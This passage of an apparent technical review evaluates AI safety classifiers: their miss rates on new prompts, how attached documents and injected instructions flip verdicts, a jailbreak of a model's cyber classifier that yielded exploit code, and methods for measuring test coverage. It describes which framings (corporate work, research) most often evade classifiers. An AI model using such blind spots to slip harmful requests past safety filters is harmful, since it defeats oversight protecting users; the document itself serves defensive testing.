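Young gives a margin of error of ±8.2 percentage points for results on the 145 new prompts. That is too small to change the result for Qwen3Guard-8B, whose accuracy fell by 57 points. Granite-Guardian's 6.5-point loss is smaller than the margin, so it could be due to chance.

Granite-Guardian's figures also depend on how the study's program sorted the model's replies into labels. By Young's count, Granite-Guardian labelled only 12.5% of the harmful prompts acceptable, but it flagged only 49.9%. The other 38% or so apparently received replies without a readable label. In 11.1% of its replies, the model answered the prompt instead of classifying it, and an NVIDIA model did the same in 13.6%. Some of these answers contained material that the models should have blocked. Granite-Guardian's effective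 recall could be anywhere from about 50% to 87%, depending on whether the system using it allows or blocks requests that get no readable label.

The wording of the instructions around each prompt also affected accuracy. Across seven versions of those instructions, ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard-8B's stayed within one point. Some differences between models may therefore reflect the set-up more than the classifier.

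Among the new prompts, the ten models did worst on 28 requests presented as ordinary corporate work, with an average error rate of 96.8%. The best model flagged only a quarter of these requests. On 47 requests presented as research, the average error rate was 76.6%. The other groups had about ten prompts each, too few to rank. Some public prompts were also hard, with an average error rate of 56.9% on 401 jailbreak prompts collected from real users.

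Young acknowledges that an author who writes the test prompts may favour styles likely to succeed. Each prompt was also a single message and was tested on each model once. The detection rate of 29% to 36% is therefore not an estimate of how often Qwen3Guard-8B would catch a real attacker, but it does show that a classifier with about 90% recall on public prompts can miss most of a set written by one researcher.

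### Results by source and category

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces GuardZoo, a much larger benchmark of 32,460 conversations from nine existing datasets. About half are unsafe, and these fall into 15 categories such as hate speech, self-harm and cyberattacks. Because the original datasets defined harm differently, the researchers relabelled everything under one scheme. They accepted a label when three commercial language models all agreed on it, which settled 20,133 conversations. Human annotators decided the other 12,327.

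They then set aside two of the nine datasets, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set, which together contain 6,663 conversations. They further trained several existing classifiers on 80% of the remaining data and tested them on the other 20% and on the two held-out datasets.

| Model after training | Accuracy, familiar sources | Accuracy, new sources | F1, familiar sources | F1, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
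| Qwen3Guard-8B | 89.0% | 81.5% | 91.3 | 36.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 88.2% | 84.8% | 90.5 | 66.1 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 88.6% | 83.9% | 90.9 | 65.6 |

Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell by less than eight points, but its F1 score fell by more than half. Together, the two scores limit its possible recall. An accuracy of 81.45% on 6,663 conversations means 1,236 errors, and with that many errors, an F1 score of 36.94 means it correctly flagged about 362 harmful conversations. ShieldGemma-9B correctly flagged about 1,026 in the same data, so the data contained at least that many harmful conversations, and Qwen3Guard-8B's recall was at most 35%. Even if all its errors were missed harmful conversations, its recall was at least 23%. By the same reasoning, ShieldGemma-9B's recall was at least 64%. Qwen3Guard-8B missed about two thirds or more of the harmful conversations, but its accuracy stayed above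 80% because most of the conversations were safe.

This is better evidence of a gap between sources than Young's test, because the training data is known, at least for the last stage of training, and the same labelling scheme covers all nine datasets. It also seems likely that the extra training on seven other datasets made the model worse at ToxicChat. Without that training, the same model scored much higher on ToxicChat in the Qwen Team's own tests, though those tests used ToxicChat's original labels, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

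For individual kinds of harm, Mo and colleagues scored how well a model names the correct category of an unsafe conversation. This differs slightly from recall, because a model can flag a conversation and still lose points by putting it in the wrong category. They grouped the 15 categories into five domains and compared one model trained on every domain with specialists trained on one domain each. The scores below are F1 averages for the 8B versions.

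| Domain | One model for everything | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 83.1 | 93.6 |
| Cybersecurity | 81.4 | 83.7 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 82.8 | 83.3 |
| Physical harm | 78.3 | 80.3 |
| Social risks | 74.2 | 71.8 |

The single model's scores varied by about nine points between domains. Agent safety, which covers cases such as an AI agent deleting a user's emails without permission, gained most from a specialist. The single model was also trained on agent-safety examples, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain this gap. Mo and colleagues attribute it to interference between tasks, meaning that one model has to learn conflicting rules. Their explanation fits agent safety well but not social risks, where the specialist did worse than the single model.

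Rare categories are harder to assess. GuardZoo has 2,259 conversations labelled only as hate speech or harassment, but 70 labelled only as child abuse. In a sample of a fifth of those 70, or 14 conversations, one extra error changes a score by about seven percentage points.

GuardZoo also shows how much a classifier's result depends on the test. Without the extra training, Llama Guard 3 8B caught roughly 60% of the unsafe conversations from the familiar sources, judging by its published accuracy and F1 score, but it caught 22% in Young's test. The two studies used different prompts and software to run the model, so quoting either number as the model's recall would be a mistake.

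### Retrieved documents and agent instructions

Many chatbots search for documents before they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If the classifier reads those documents together with the request, its verdict can change. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five classifiers on 6,795 harmful requests, once alone and once with five Wikipedia passages picked by a search program. The passages were harmless and the requests stayed the same, so a robust classifier would have given the same verdict both times.

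On average, 10.9% of the verdicts changed, with a range of 3% to 24% across the five classifiers. Because every request was harmful, each change either created a miss or corrected one, and 72% created a miss. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, with about 24% of its verdicts changing. Roughly 90% of those changes created misses, so its miss rate rose by about 19 percentage points (21.6 points of new misses minus 2.4 points of corrections).

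She and colleagues also tested the classifiers on 54,179 answers from eight language models. Adding the documents changed 8.4% of those verdicts on average. The answers had no agreed labels, so the researchers read 150 of the changed cases and found that 64% had gone from right to wrong. The classifiers' stability ranking also differed between requests and answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, a general model that they instructed to act as a classifier, was the second most stable on requests and the least stable on answers. A developer who plans to use one classifier for requests and answers should test it on both.

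A developer can avoid the problem with requests by showing the classifier only what the user wrote. The classifier then can't see an injected instruction, which is text that an attacker plants in a web page, email or other document for an AI agent to obey. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) tested 23 models as classifiers on 132 instructions from an agent benchmark, of which 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were the goals of injected instructions. The AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, so even the best model often rated an ordinary task as more suspicious than an attacker's goal. Gemma-2-9B, one of the better models, wrongly blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks when its threshold was set to miss at most 10% of the attackers' goals.

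Detection is difficult partly because the same instruction can be acceptable from the user and harmful from a stranger's email. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair had the same instruction and the same agent action, and differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. A model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised case the more suspicious score in 96.7% of pairs. A model with 3 billion did so in 56.1%, and one with 0.5 billion in 50%, which is no better than guessing. No classifier that reads the instruction without its source could beat 50% on these pairs, regardless of its training.

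Small changes to the text also affected detection here. When Ray added the same passage of 16 tokens (words or parts of words) to the input of 11 of the models, the miss rate on the 35 injected goals rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of those models. The exact size of each rise is uncertain because there were only 35 goals, but all eight rises were statistically significant after accounting for the small sample.

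### Languages and images

There is less evidence on languages. All the prompts in Young's test were in English, and Mo and colleagues note that holding out two datasets does not test how a classifier handles a new language. Neither study compares dialects.

Young cites earlier work in which guardrails consistently did worse on content in other languages. But in another study the paper cites, which covered ten languages, widely used languages were safer than rarer ones for ordinary harmful requests and more vulnerable to deliberate attacks. That study was about the safety of language models, so it can't establish how a separate classifier behaves. A developer should test for a gap like the Welsh one, but shouldn't assume it will be the same size, or even go in the same direction, for every kind of request.

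Tests of image classifiers can also undercount harmful content. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI uses the consensus of ten judgements from a grading model to decide which generated images break its policy. It then measures what share of those images each layer of protection caught, and what share the prompt check caught after the image check missed them. This is a sensible way to find out whether a second layer is worth having. But harmful images that the grader fails to recognise aren't counted, just as the mislabelled Welsh prompts weren't, and results broken down only by layer don't show whether detection is weak for one type of image.

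### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers meant to block help with cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total red-teaming these safeguards. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, though the company expected that narrower ones existed.

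On June 12 the US government issued an export-control directive barring foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic then trained a new classifier. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

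Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which has a strong commercial reason to present the gap as minor. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* gives a similar account of the Amazon report, but appears to take it from Anthropic's announcement.

Anthropic's defence relies on what it calls a safety margin. The company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Suppose that harmful requests usually score about 0.9, routine security work scores about 0.6, and the classifier blocks anything above 0.5. A trick that lowers every score by 0.2 would get the routine work through, at 0.4, but the classifier would still block the harmful requests, at 0.7. On this view, the Amazon researchers got through requests that fell within the margin,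 but nothing dangerous. At launch, Anthropic had already described the safeguards as stricter than ideal and warned that they would sometimes block harmless requests.

Anthropic also tried the same tasks on other models. It found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave an attacker very little that wasn't already available.

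A margin protects against a trick that lowers all scores by a modest amount, but not against a blind spot, where the classifier may score a seriously harmful request at 0.1. Such a blind spot could exist even if thousands of hours of red-teaming turn up no universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak has to work on many kinds of request, so a classifier can resist one and still miss a single kind of harmful request.

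The exploit code is also hard to fit into the margin. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published the four categories that its cyber classifiers are supposed to distinguish:

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction as a margin |
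| Benign use | Debugging | Allow, apart from false positives |

The vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers found probably belong under low-risk dual use, as the company argues. But code that exploits a vulnerability looks like high-risk dual use, which the classifiers are meant to block. The classifiers therefore seem to have missed at least one request that they should have caught under the company's own later categories. The miss is less serious because other models could write the same code.

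The government's reasoning is much less clear. Anthropic says that the directive didn't specify the security concern and that, as of June 12, officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The government may have considered the exploit code dangerous in itself or a sign that worse was possible. It lifted the controls after the retraining, which is consistent with either explanation. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That supports the company's position, though the company is the source of the report.

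Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but doesn't give the number of attempts. That figure measures recall on one known technique after training against it. It's useful for checking that later versions still block the technique, but it's weak evidence about similar techniques that nobody has reported. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

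Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating how severe a cyber jailbreak is, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google among its partners. It runs from CJS-0, which is informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating adds up scores for four properties:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
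- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker can find or obtain it

A jailbreak that scores zero on the first property gets CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Reviewers can raise the level that the scores produce but can't lower it.

The baseline of existing tools changes over time. The draft gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, but today it would get CJS-0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell. If the company's account of the Amazon report is right, the Fable 5 bypass would presumably get CJS-0 too.

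A common scale based on what an attacker gains is reasonable and would help developers decide what to fix first, but it measures severity, not recall. A classifier could miss every request in some region and still receive CJS-0 because weaker models answer those requests too. If the model later gains abilities in that region that no other tool has, the same unfixed gap becomes dangerous. Developers should record such gaps even when the current rating is zero.

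### Missing data, unfamiliar formats and policy boundaries

A high miss rate alone doesn't show why a classifier is missing things, and the right fix depends on the cause. More training examples will help if the classifier has seen too few of some kind, but they won't settle a disagreement about what it should block.

The evidence that missing training data causes gaps comes mainly from adding the data and retesting. On the familiar GuardZoo sources, training raised the F1 score of Llama Guard 3 1B from 25.2 to 89.9. In its technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier that reads a written policy, OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform it. Neither result completely isolates the effect of missing data, because labelled examples also teach a classifier where the labellers draw the line. Part of Llama Guard's gain probably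 came from learning GuardZoo's definitions.

Training a classifier on new material can also weaken what it learned earlier. Mo and colleagues trained Qwen3Guard models on five domains one after another, and the models became worse at identifying the correct categories as training progressed. A developer who closes one gap this way needs to retest the other regions.

Format is easier to isolate, because a researcher can keep the request and change only what surrounds it. She and her colleagues did this, so neither the topic nor the policy can explain the changed verdicts. Adding one document changed many verdicts, and adding more had little further effect on most of the classifiers, so length is probably not the main problem. Replacing relevant passages with random ones made verdicts on requests change less often for three classifiers and more often for two. Asking the gpt-oss models to reason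 for longer helped only slightly, as did instructions that took the added documents into account. More training on requests with documents attached might work better, in which case the format problem would partly be a data problem too.

Young's new prompts can't separate these causes because they differ from the public prompts in wording and framing, and may also differ in whether the models saw them during training. Young suggests that Qwen3Guard-8B may have learned from the public test prompts, but acknowledges that this can't be proved. Policy may also play a part. One of the paper's examples of a harmful new prompt asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). Many developers would want their chatbot to answer that. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed very closely, but this shows only that they applied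 the same standard, which may not be the one the classifier was trained to follow.

A gap that comes from a policy boundary can disappear without any improvement in the classifier. Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, is allowed to help users find software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic cites this as one reason its cyber safeguards now produce 60% fewer false positives. Some requests that the classifier was supposed to block under the old policy are now allowed, so the 60% reduction reflects both better detection and a change in the rules. Most of what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 in June would probably be allowed under the new policy, but the exploit code would not, because Fable 5.1 still isn't supposed to develop exploits.

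## How much of the input space a test set covers

Coverage is the share of a stated list or space of input types that a test set reaches. Young's test set included 28 requests presented as corporate work, which showed how badly guardrail models handle them. A test set without any such requests would have missed the problem. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), a paper on public red-team exercises, describes coverage of a system's whole "harm surface" as the main aim of red-teaming in practice.

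Coverage is the share of categories on a chosen list that contain at least one test prompt, so it depends on the list. Suppose the developer in the running example sorts the 2,000 harmful prompts into 12 topics, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, and finds at least one prompt in each. Coverage is 100%. The developer then divides each topic into ten subtopics and finds prompts in 90 of the 120. Coverage is now 75%, although the prompts are the same. A coverage figure therefore means little without its list, and two test sets can be compared on coverage only if the same list is used for both.

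Testers usually measure coverage as a share of a list of categories, the combinations of several attributes, the areas of an embedding space, or the internal parts of the model.

### Lists of categories

When testers use a list of categories, coverage is the share of categories that contain at least one test. An empty category is an obvious gap that testers can fill quickly. Counting the prompts in each category also shows imbalance. *ASTRAL* (2025), a tool that writes test prompts for language models, cites a finding that existing safety datasets have fewer prompts about political beliefs than about sexually explicit content.

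A count of the topics covered can't show that the list of topics is incomplete. The developer's 12 topics don't distinguish prompts by language, so coverage would still be 100% if someone deleted all 20 Welsh prompts. Kennedy and colleagues report a criticism that in-house red teams favour the developer's classification of harms over those that users might suggest. Their remedy is to recruit more widely. One of their exercises enrolled 457 US residents, and another, with a Singapore government agency, involved nine countries and languages. Such a group is more likely to suggest testing in Welsh, but nobody has a complete list to check its suggestions against.

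Some papers count a category as covered only when an attack in it succeeds. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B for six kinds of misbehaviour, including data leaks and misuse of tools. They score each answer for each category, and their coverage score is

coverage = (number of categories in which the highest score exceeds a threshold) / 6.

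The formula uses only the highest score, so one failure is enough to fill a category. The comparison covered five methods, each with the same number of queries.

| Method | Failures found | Categories with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 5 | 4 of 6 |
| Human experts | 12 | 5 of 6 |
| Published attack templates | 18 | 6 of 6 |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier program | 23 | 6 of 6 |
| Their own program | 47 | 6 of 6 |

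Three methods have full coverage, although one of them found more than twice as many failures as either of the others. The templates covered one category with a single failure. Full coverage is easy to reach when the list of categories is coarse, and after that a thorough test and a thin one get the same score.

A coarse list of categories is still useful for noticing that a search is stuck, even when the total number of failures barely changes. When Wei and colleagues removed their program's requirement to cover the categories, it found 44 failures instead of 47, but all 44 were in two categories.

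### A finer list, and what success adds

A test set can easily cover every category on a coarse list, so one remedy is to use a finer list. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) presents a program, AutoPI, that tests AI agents with injected instructions. AutoPI works from a published list of 6 classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques for constructing these instructions, and the paper reports the share at each level with at least one success. The results below are for Qwen3.6-35B, an open model. The success rates compare methods given equal compute, but the technique counts come from test runs in which the methods compared with AutoPI had more than their equal share of attempts.

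| Program | Scenarios broken | Classes | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full sweep | 42.9% | 6 of 6 | 31 of 34 | 78 of 132 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 6 of 6 | 22 of 34 | 48 of 132 |
| CtH | 84.1% | 6 of 6 | 21 of 34 | 38 of 132 |

All three programs cover every class, but they cover between 29% and 59% of the sub-techniques. The program with the highest success rate has the lowest coverage, because more than 99% of its successes used the same technique. A developer who fixed that one weakness might think the system had become much safer.

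Part of AutoPI's lead comes from its larger number of successes, which will usually include more techniques. Damianakis and Psounis therefore also compared samples of 98 successes from each program. AutoPI's samples covered 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner's 20.4 and CtH's 16.5, which cuts AutoPI's lead over PIMiner from nine techniques to two and a half. Scoring a program on the list that guides it is also somewhat circular. The researchers reduced this problem by labelling every attack from its text alone, regardless of the intended technique.

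A count of successes also depends on the system under attack. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI's successes covered only 9 techniques and 10 sub-techniques, because it broke only 6 of 97 scenarios. The labelling was also stricter in that test. AutoPI had the same list of 132 sub-techniques to work through in both tests. If a classifier caught every attack, the count would be zero however thorough the test was. Testers should therefore report both the share of the list they tried, which is the coverage defined above, and the share that succeeded at least once.

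Leaving attack classes out of a test can make a system look safer than it is. An attacker can use whichever class works best, so the system's true strength is its lowest resistance across all classes. The lowest resistance among only the tested classes may be higher than that, but never lower. Even including a class may not be enough. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an attacker with a free choice of techniques in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular kind of technique. The unrestricted attacker apparently used that technique too little to discover how well it worked.

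### Combinations of attributes

Some gaps appear only when attributes combine, such as when a classifier misses stories in one language, so testers cross several attributes in a grid. *ASTRAL* crosses harm category, writing style and persuasion technique, and notes that language could be added. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) crosses 9 kinds of risk with 12 attack strategies to get 108 pairs. Adding 2 attack stages and 5 places where an agent stores information gives 1,080 cells. Its benchmark of 330 cases can cover at most 31% of the cells, but averages about three cases per risk–strategy pair. *AutoRedClaw* counts the cases for every combination and steers new ones towards combinations with fewer cases, because a generator without this steering tends to repeat the same few pairs.

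The number of possible combinations grows quickly as a developer adds dimensions to test. If a developer wants to test 12 harm topics, 15 languages, 10 formats and 4 conversation lengths, there are 12 × 15 × 10 × 4 = 7,200 combinations. A set of 1,000 tests can cover at most 14% of them, and only if no two tests share a combination.

The same 1,000 tests cover a much larger share of the pairs of values, such as Welsh with stories or fraud with long conversations, than of the cells. There are only 598 pairs: 180 of topic and language, 120 of topic and format, 48 of topic and length, 150 of language and format, 60 of language and length, and 40 of format and length. The table shows the expected coverage if the developer picks each test at random, with every cell equally likely.

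| Denominator | Total | Reached by 1,000 random tests | Fewest tests that reach all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 41 | 41 (100%) | 15 |
| Pairs of values | 598 | about 597 (over 99%) | 180 |
| Triples of values | 3,600 | about 2,215 (62%) | 1,800 |
| Complete cells | 7,200 | about 934 (13%) | 7,200 |

A developer could truthfully report coverage of 13% or of over 99% for this test set.

A test set that contains every pair is called a covering array. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long promoted these arrays for testing ordinary software, arguing that most software faults require only one condition or a combination of two. Each test in the example contains six pairs, one for each combination of two of its four attributes, so a small set can contain all 598.

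The array needs at least 180 tests, because there are 180 pairs of topic and language and each test can contain only one. To build it with exactly 180, the developer draws a table with 12 rows for the topics and 15 columns for the languages, and each box becomes one test. The developer fills in the ten formats diagonally, so that every row and every column contains all ten, and then places the four conversation lengths so that each occurs in every row, in every column and with every format.

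### Failures that a covering array misses

An array that covers every pair of values may not cover every triple. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing image and other deep-learning systems, explains that such an array leaves the remaining factors unconstrained. Suppose the classifier catches harmful medical questions in Welsh, except when the user sets them out as a table. The array has exactly one test that combines medicine and Welsh, and that test uses one of the ten formats. Unless that format is a table, the classifier will flag the test and the gap will go undetected.

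The 180 tests cover 180 of the 1,800 possible triples of topic, language and format, so they will miss 90% of the failures that depend on a specific triple of this kind. They cover a quarter of the triples of topic, language and length, because there are only four lengths. An array covering every triple would catch both kinds of failure but needs at least 1,800 tests. Catching every failure that depends on all four attributes requires all 7,200 combinations.

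NIST's argument that testing small combinations is usually enough is based on ordinary software, where a fault is often in a particular branch of the program. A neural network has no such branches, so the argument may not apply to it. Until someone counts how many attributes real misses depend on, testing pairs of attributes is a reasonable compromise, but there is little evidence that it is enough.

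The guarantee also depends on how testers divide inputs into attributes, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) points out for models that answer questions about images. If the developer treats language and format as one attribute with 150 values, covering every pair takes at least 1,800 tests, which would include the Welsh medical table. Two developers could both report testing every pair even if one ran ten times as many tests as the other.

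Even a complete grid with one test per cell can't be used to estimate recall in each cell, because that takes many tests per cell. If the classifier catches nothing in a cell, the one test there will be a miss. But a classifier with a 2% miss rate will produce about 144 misses over 7,200 tests, and a single miss from a cell where it catches nothing will look the same as the others.

Covering arrays are useful because testers can group the results by language or topic. In the array of 180 tests, each language appears in 12 and each topic in 15, so a classifier that misses everything in Welsh will fail all 12 Welsh tests. The developer then knows where to collect more prompts. Testers can use the array to look for gaps that span a whole language or topic with few tests, but it is weak at ruling out smaller gaps.

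### Distance between texts

Grids and lists contain only what somebody thought to name. Embeddings avoid this limit. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model, called the encoder, computes for a text so that similar texts lie close together. Cosine distance measures how far apart two embeddings are by the angle between them. It is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

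Damianakis and Psounis average this distance over all pairs of successful attacks. The average is easy to calculate and falls if a test set consists mostly of near-copies. But it measures spread, not coverage, because it doesn't compare the test set with the whole input space. Suppose a test set has 50 copies of one prompt and 50 copies of another, at a distance of 1 from each other. The average distance is about 0.51. A set of 100 different prompts, each at a distance of 0.5 from all the others, has a slightly lower average of 0.50, even though it contains 50 times as many distinct prompts.

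Damianakis and Psounis also report the Vendi score, which estimates how many completely different texts would give the same variety. It is 2 for the set of copies and about 19 for the set of 100 prompts, so it works much better in this case. Neither measure shows which parts of the space are empty.

To measure coverage as a fraction, testers need a reference collection, such as a large pool of prompts that a program sorts into clusters of similar ones. Coverage is then the share of clusters that contain at least one test. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 32 clusters, formed from a language model's internal activity instead of ordinary text embeddings. An empty cluster may reveal a region that nobody had named, which a list can't do. But the clusters come from the pool, so if the pool has no Welsh prompts, there will be no Welsh cluster, and the coverage figure won't reveal a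 lack of Welsh tests.

The classifier may also give different results for prompts that the encoder places close together. Many multilingual encoders place a sentence close to its translations, so a harmful Welsh prompt would be near its English equivalent, and an English-only test set would appear to cover it. But the classifier in the running example gives opposite results for the two prompts.

Different encoders can also rank test sets differently. Over all scenarios, PIMiner's successes were about as varied as AutoPI's when measured with one encoder and more varied when measured with another. On the harder scenarios, AutoPI's successes were more varied with both encoders. Damianakis and Psounis warn that small changes to wording can increase the distance between embeddings without adding a new technique. Embeddings are probably most useful for removing near-copies and suggesting where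 to look, with a person reading samples from each cluster.

### Activity inside the model

Software testers often measure how much of a program's code their tests run. In 2017, researchers adapted the idea to neural networks. A neuron is one of the many units in a network that produce a number as it processes an input, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons that become active at least once during a test:

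neuron coverage = (neurons whose highest value over all tests is at least *t*) / (all neurons),

where *t* is a threshold that the tester chooses. The attraction is that nobody has to list harms or languages. A neuron that no test activates might take part in some behaviour that the test set never triggers.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, examined whether this works for language models. For the classification tasks, they started with 5,000 texts that the model had classified correctly. Neuron coverage for two of the models was:

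| Threshold *t* | BERT | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| 0.50 | 99.9% | 60.3% |
| 0.75 | 83.0% | 37.1% |

A test set can reach full neuron coverage without finding any failures. One test set did this on BERT, a small language model that developers often train as a classifier (coverage was 100.0%, to the nearest tenth of a percent). For Llama 2, the coverage figure depends mainly on the threshold for counting a neuron as activated.

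They then made small changes to the texts, such as misspelling a word. Some changes left the model's answer correct and others made it wrong. If neuron coverage were a good guide to failures, adding the changed texts that caused errors should have raised it much more than adding the ones the model still answered correctly. The difference was only 0.32%. Most of the increase apparently came from the texts being new.

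Neuron coverage worked better as a measure of variety. It changed as expected in 26 of 33 set-ups when the texts became more varied, and in 30 of 33 when their categories became more balanced. Using it to guide the search for errors helped a little, with a gain of 4.56% according to the paper's abstract and 3.35% according to its introduction. Ren and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage can help to assess simple diversity but gives little real help in finding errors.

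Even as a measure of variety, coverage has faults. A good measure would hardly change when a test set gains only reworded copies of its existing questions. When *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) added such copies, coverage rose by between 2.77% and 33.02%, depending on which of five versions of the measure the paper used.

RACC is an attempt to improve on ordinary neuron coverage measures by ignoring activity unrelated to safety. Wei, Zhang and colleagues feed a language model 100 harmful prompts, record its internal activity and extract the 64 directions along which that activity varies most. They then measure how many of these directions a test set activates, how many pairs of directions it activates together, and how many of the 32 clusters it reaches. When they added harmless prompts to the SorryBench test set, ordinary neuron measures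 rose by 21.56% on average, while RACC's measures rose by 0.76%. With the number of prompts fixed at 100, RACC's measures rose as the prompts covered more categories of harm.

This addresses the complaint that irrelevant inputs raise neuron coverage. But coverage still depends on the choice of denominator, because the 100 prompts decide which directions count. If those prompts omit a kind of harm, it may have no direction of its own, and a test set could reach 100% without including it. The experiments also used language models that write answers, and a safety classifier's internal activity may be organised differently. Both methods require access to a classifier's internals, which outside testers of most commercial classifiers don't have.

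### What testers are told to look for

A tester's instructions affect which inputs end up in the test set. Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed 228 red-team exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) and found that instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. Some covered any bad behaviour, while others named one risk and defined it in detail.

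They then ran an experiment with AI attackers in place of people. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises, including ones by Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, and rewrote each for three domains of harm. Each domain had three levels of detail: the domain itself, a part of it, or one specific harm. This gave 45 versions. An attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each version and refined them against five target models, for 22,500 attacks. A judge model labelled the answers, and 20,812 results were usable.

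| Domain | Whole domain named | Part of it named | One specific harm named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

Judged by attack success rate, the models look weakest on psychological harm when the instructions name the whole domain or one specific harm, but weakest on autonomy when the instructions use the intermediate level of detail. A developer who used these results to decide what to fix first would choose differently depending on how the instructions were worded.

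Other features of the instructions were associated with similar differences in success rate. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The rate was 15.1% with definitions of harm and 18.7% without. It was 18.0% for short instructions, 14.9% for medium-length ones, and 19.2% for long ones. In the statistical model, a typical change of domain multiplies the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplies them by 1.31. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively.

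The evidence on level of detail is stronger than the evidence on examples and definitions, because the experiment varied the level of detail deliberately. Examples and definitions came with the original five sets of instructions, so other differences between those sets may explain the gaps. Even the results on detail don't separate the effect of wording from the effect of subject, since a specific harm may be easier or harder to elicit than the rest of its domain. The four features of the instructions together explain only about 6% of the variation in outcomes.

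Feffer and colleagues conclude that risk coverage is largely a design decision, and that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms that testers weren't told to look for. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it measured how often attacks on a named harm succeeded, not which harms testers would find if left to choose. Human testers might also respond to instructions differently. But the conclusion hardly needs an experiment, since testers told to look for physical harm will produce few prompts about anything else. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions with the results or, if the exact text could help attackers, describing its main features, such as which harms it lists and whether it includes examples.

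## Dividing the test set into strata

One prompt is enough to cover a region, but measuring the miss rate there takes many. In stratified testing, the tester divides the harmful inputs into regions, called strata, before testing begins. Each stratum has its own number of cases, chosen so that every region of interest has enough, and the tester reports a result for each. Pollsters do the same when they interview extra people in a small province so that they can report on it separately.

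The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the harmful inputs into strata, with a rule that puts each prompt in exactly one.
2. Set a miss rate that no stratum may exceed, with stricter limits for some strata if necessary.
3. Work out how many cases each stratum needs to show that it meets its limit.
4. Collect more prompts than necessary for each stratum and draw the test cases from them at random.
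5. Report the result for every stratum, and put the worst one beside the overall figure.

Testers have to define the strata before they see the results, because regions drawn afterward prove little. A tester who has seen the misses could also hide a weak region by merging it with a strong one. Testers should report the result for the worst stratum beside the overall figure, because an attacker can send every request from that stratum.

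### Choosing the strata

The developer in the running example might start with six strata:

| Stratum | Reason | Highest acceptable miss rate | Cases needed, if the classifier misses none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Severity | 1% | 299 |
| Calm technical wording | Expected difficulty | 5% | 59 |
| Welsh | Language | 5% | 59 |
| Retrieved documents attached | Format | 5% | 59 |
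| Presented as corporate work | Past failures | 5% | 59 |
| All other harmful requests | Remainder | 5% | 59 |

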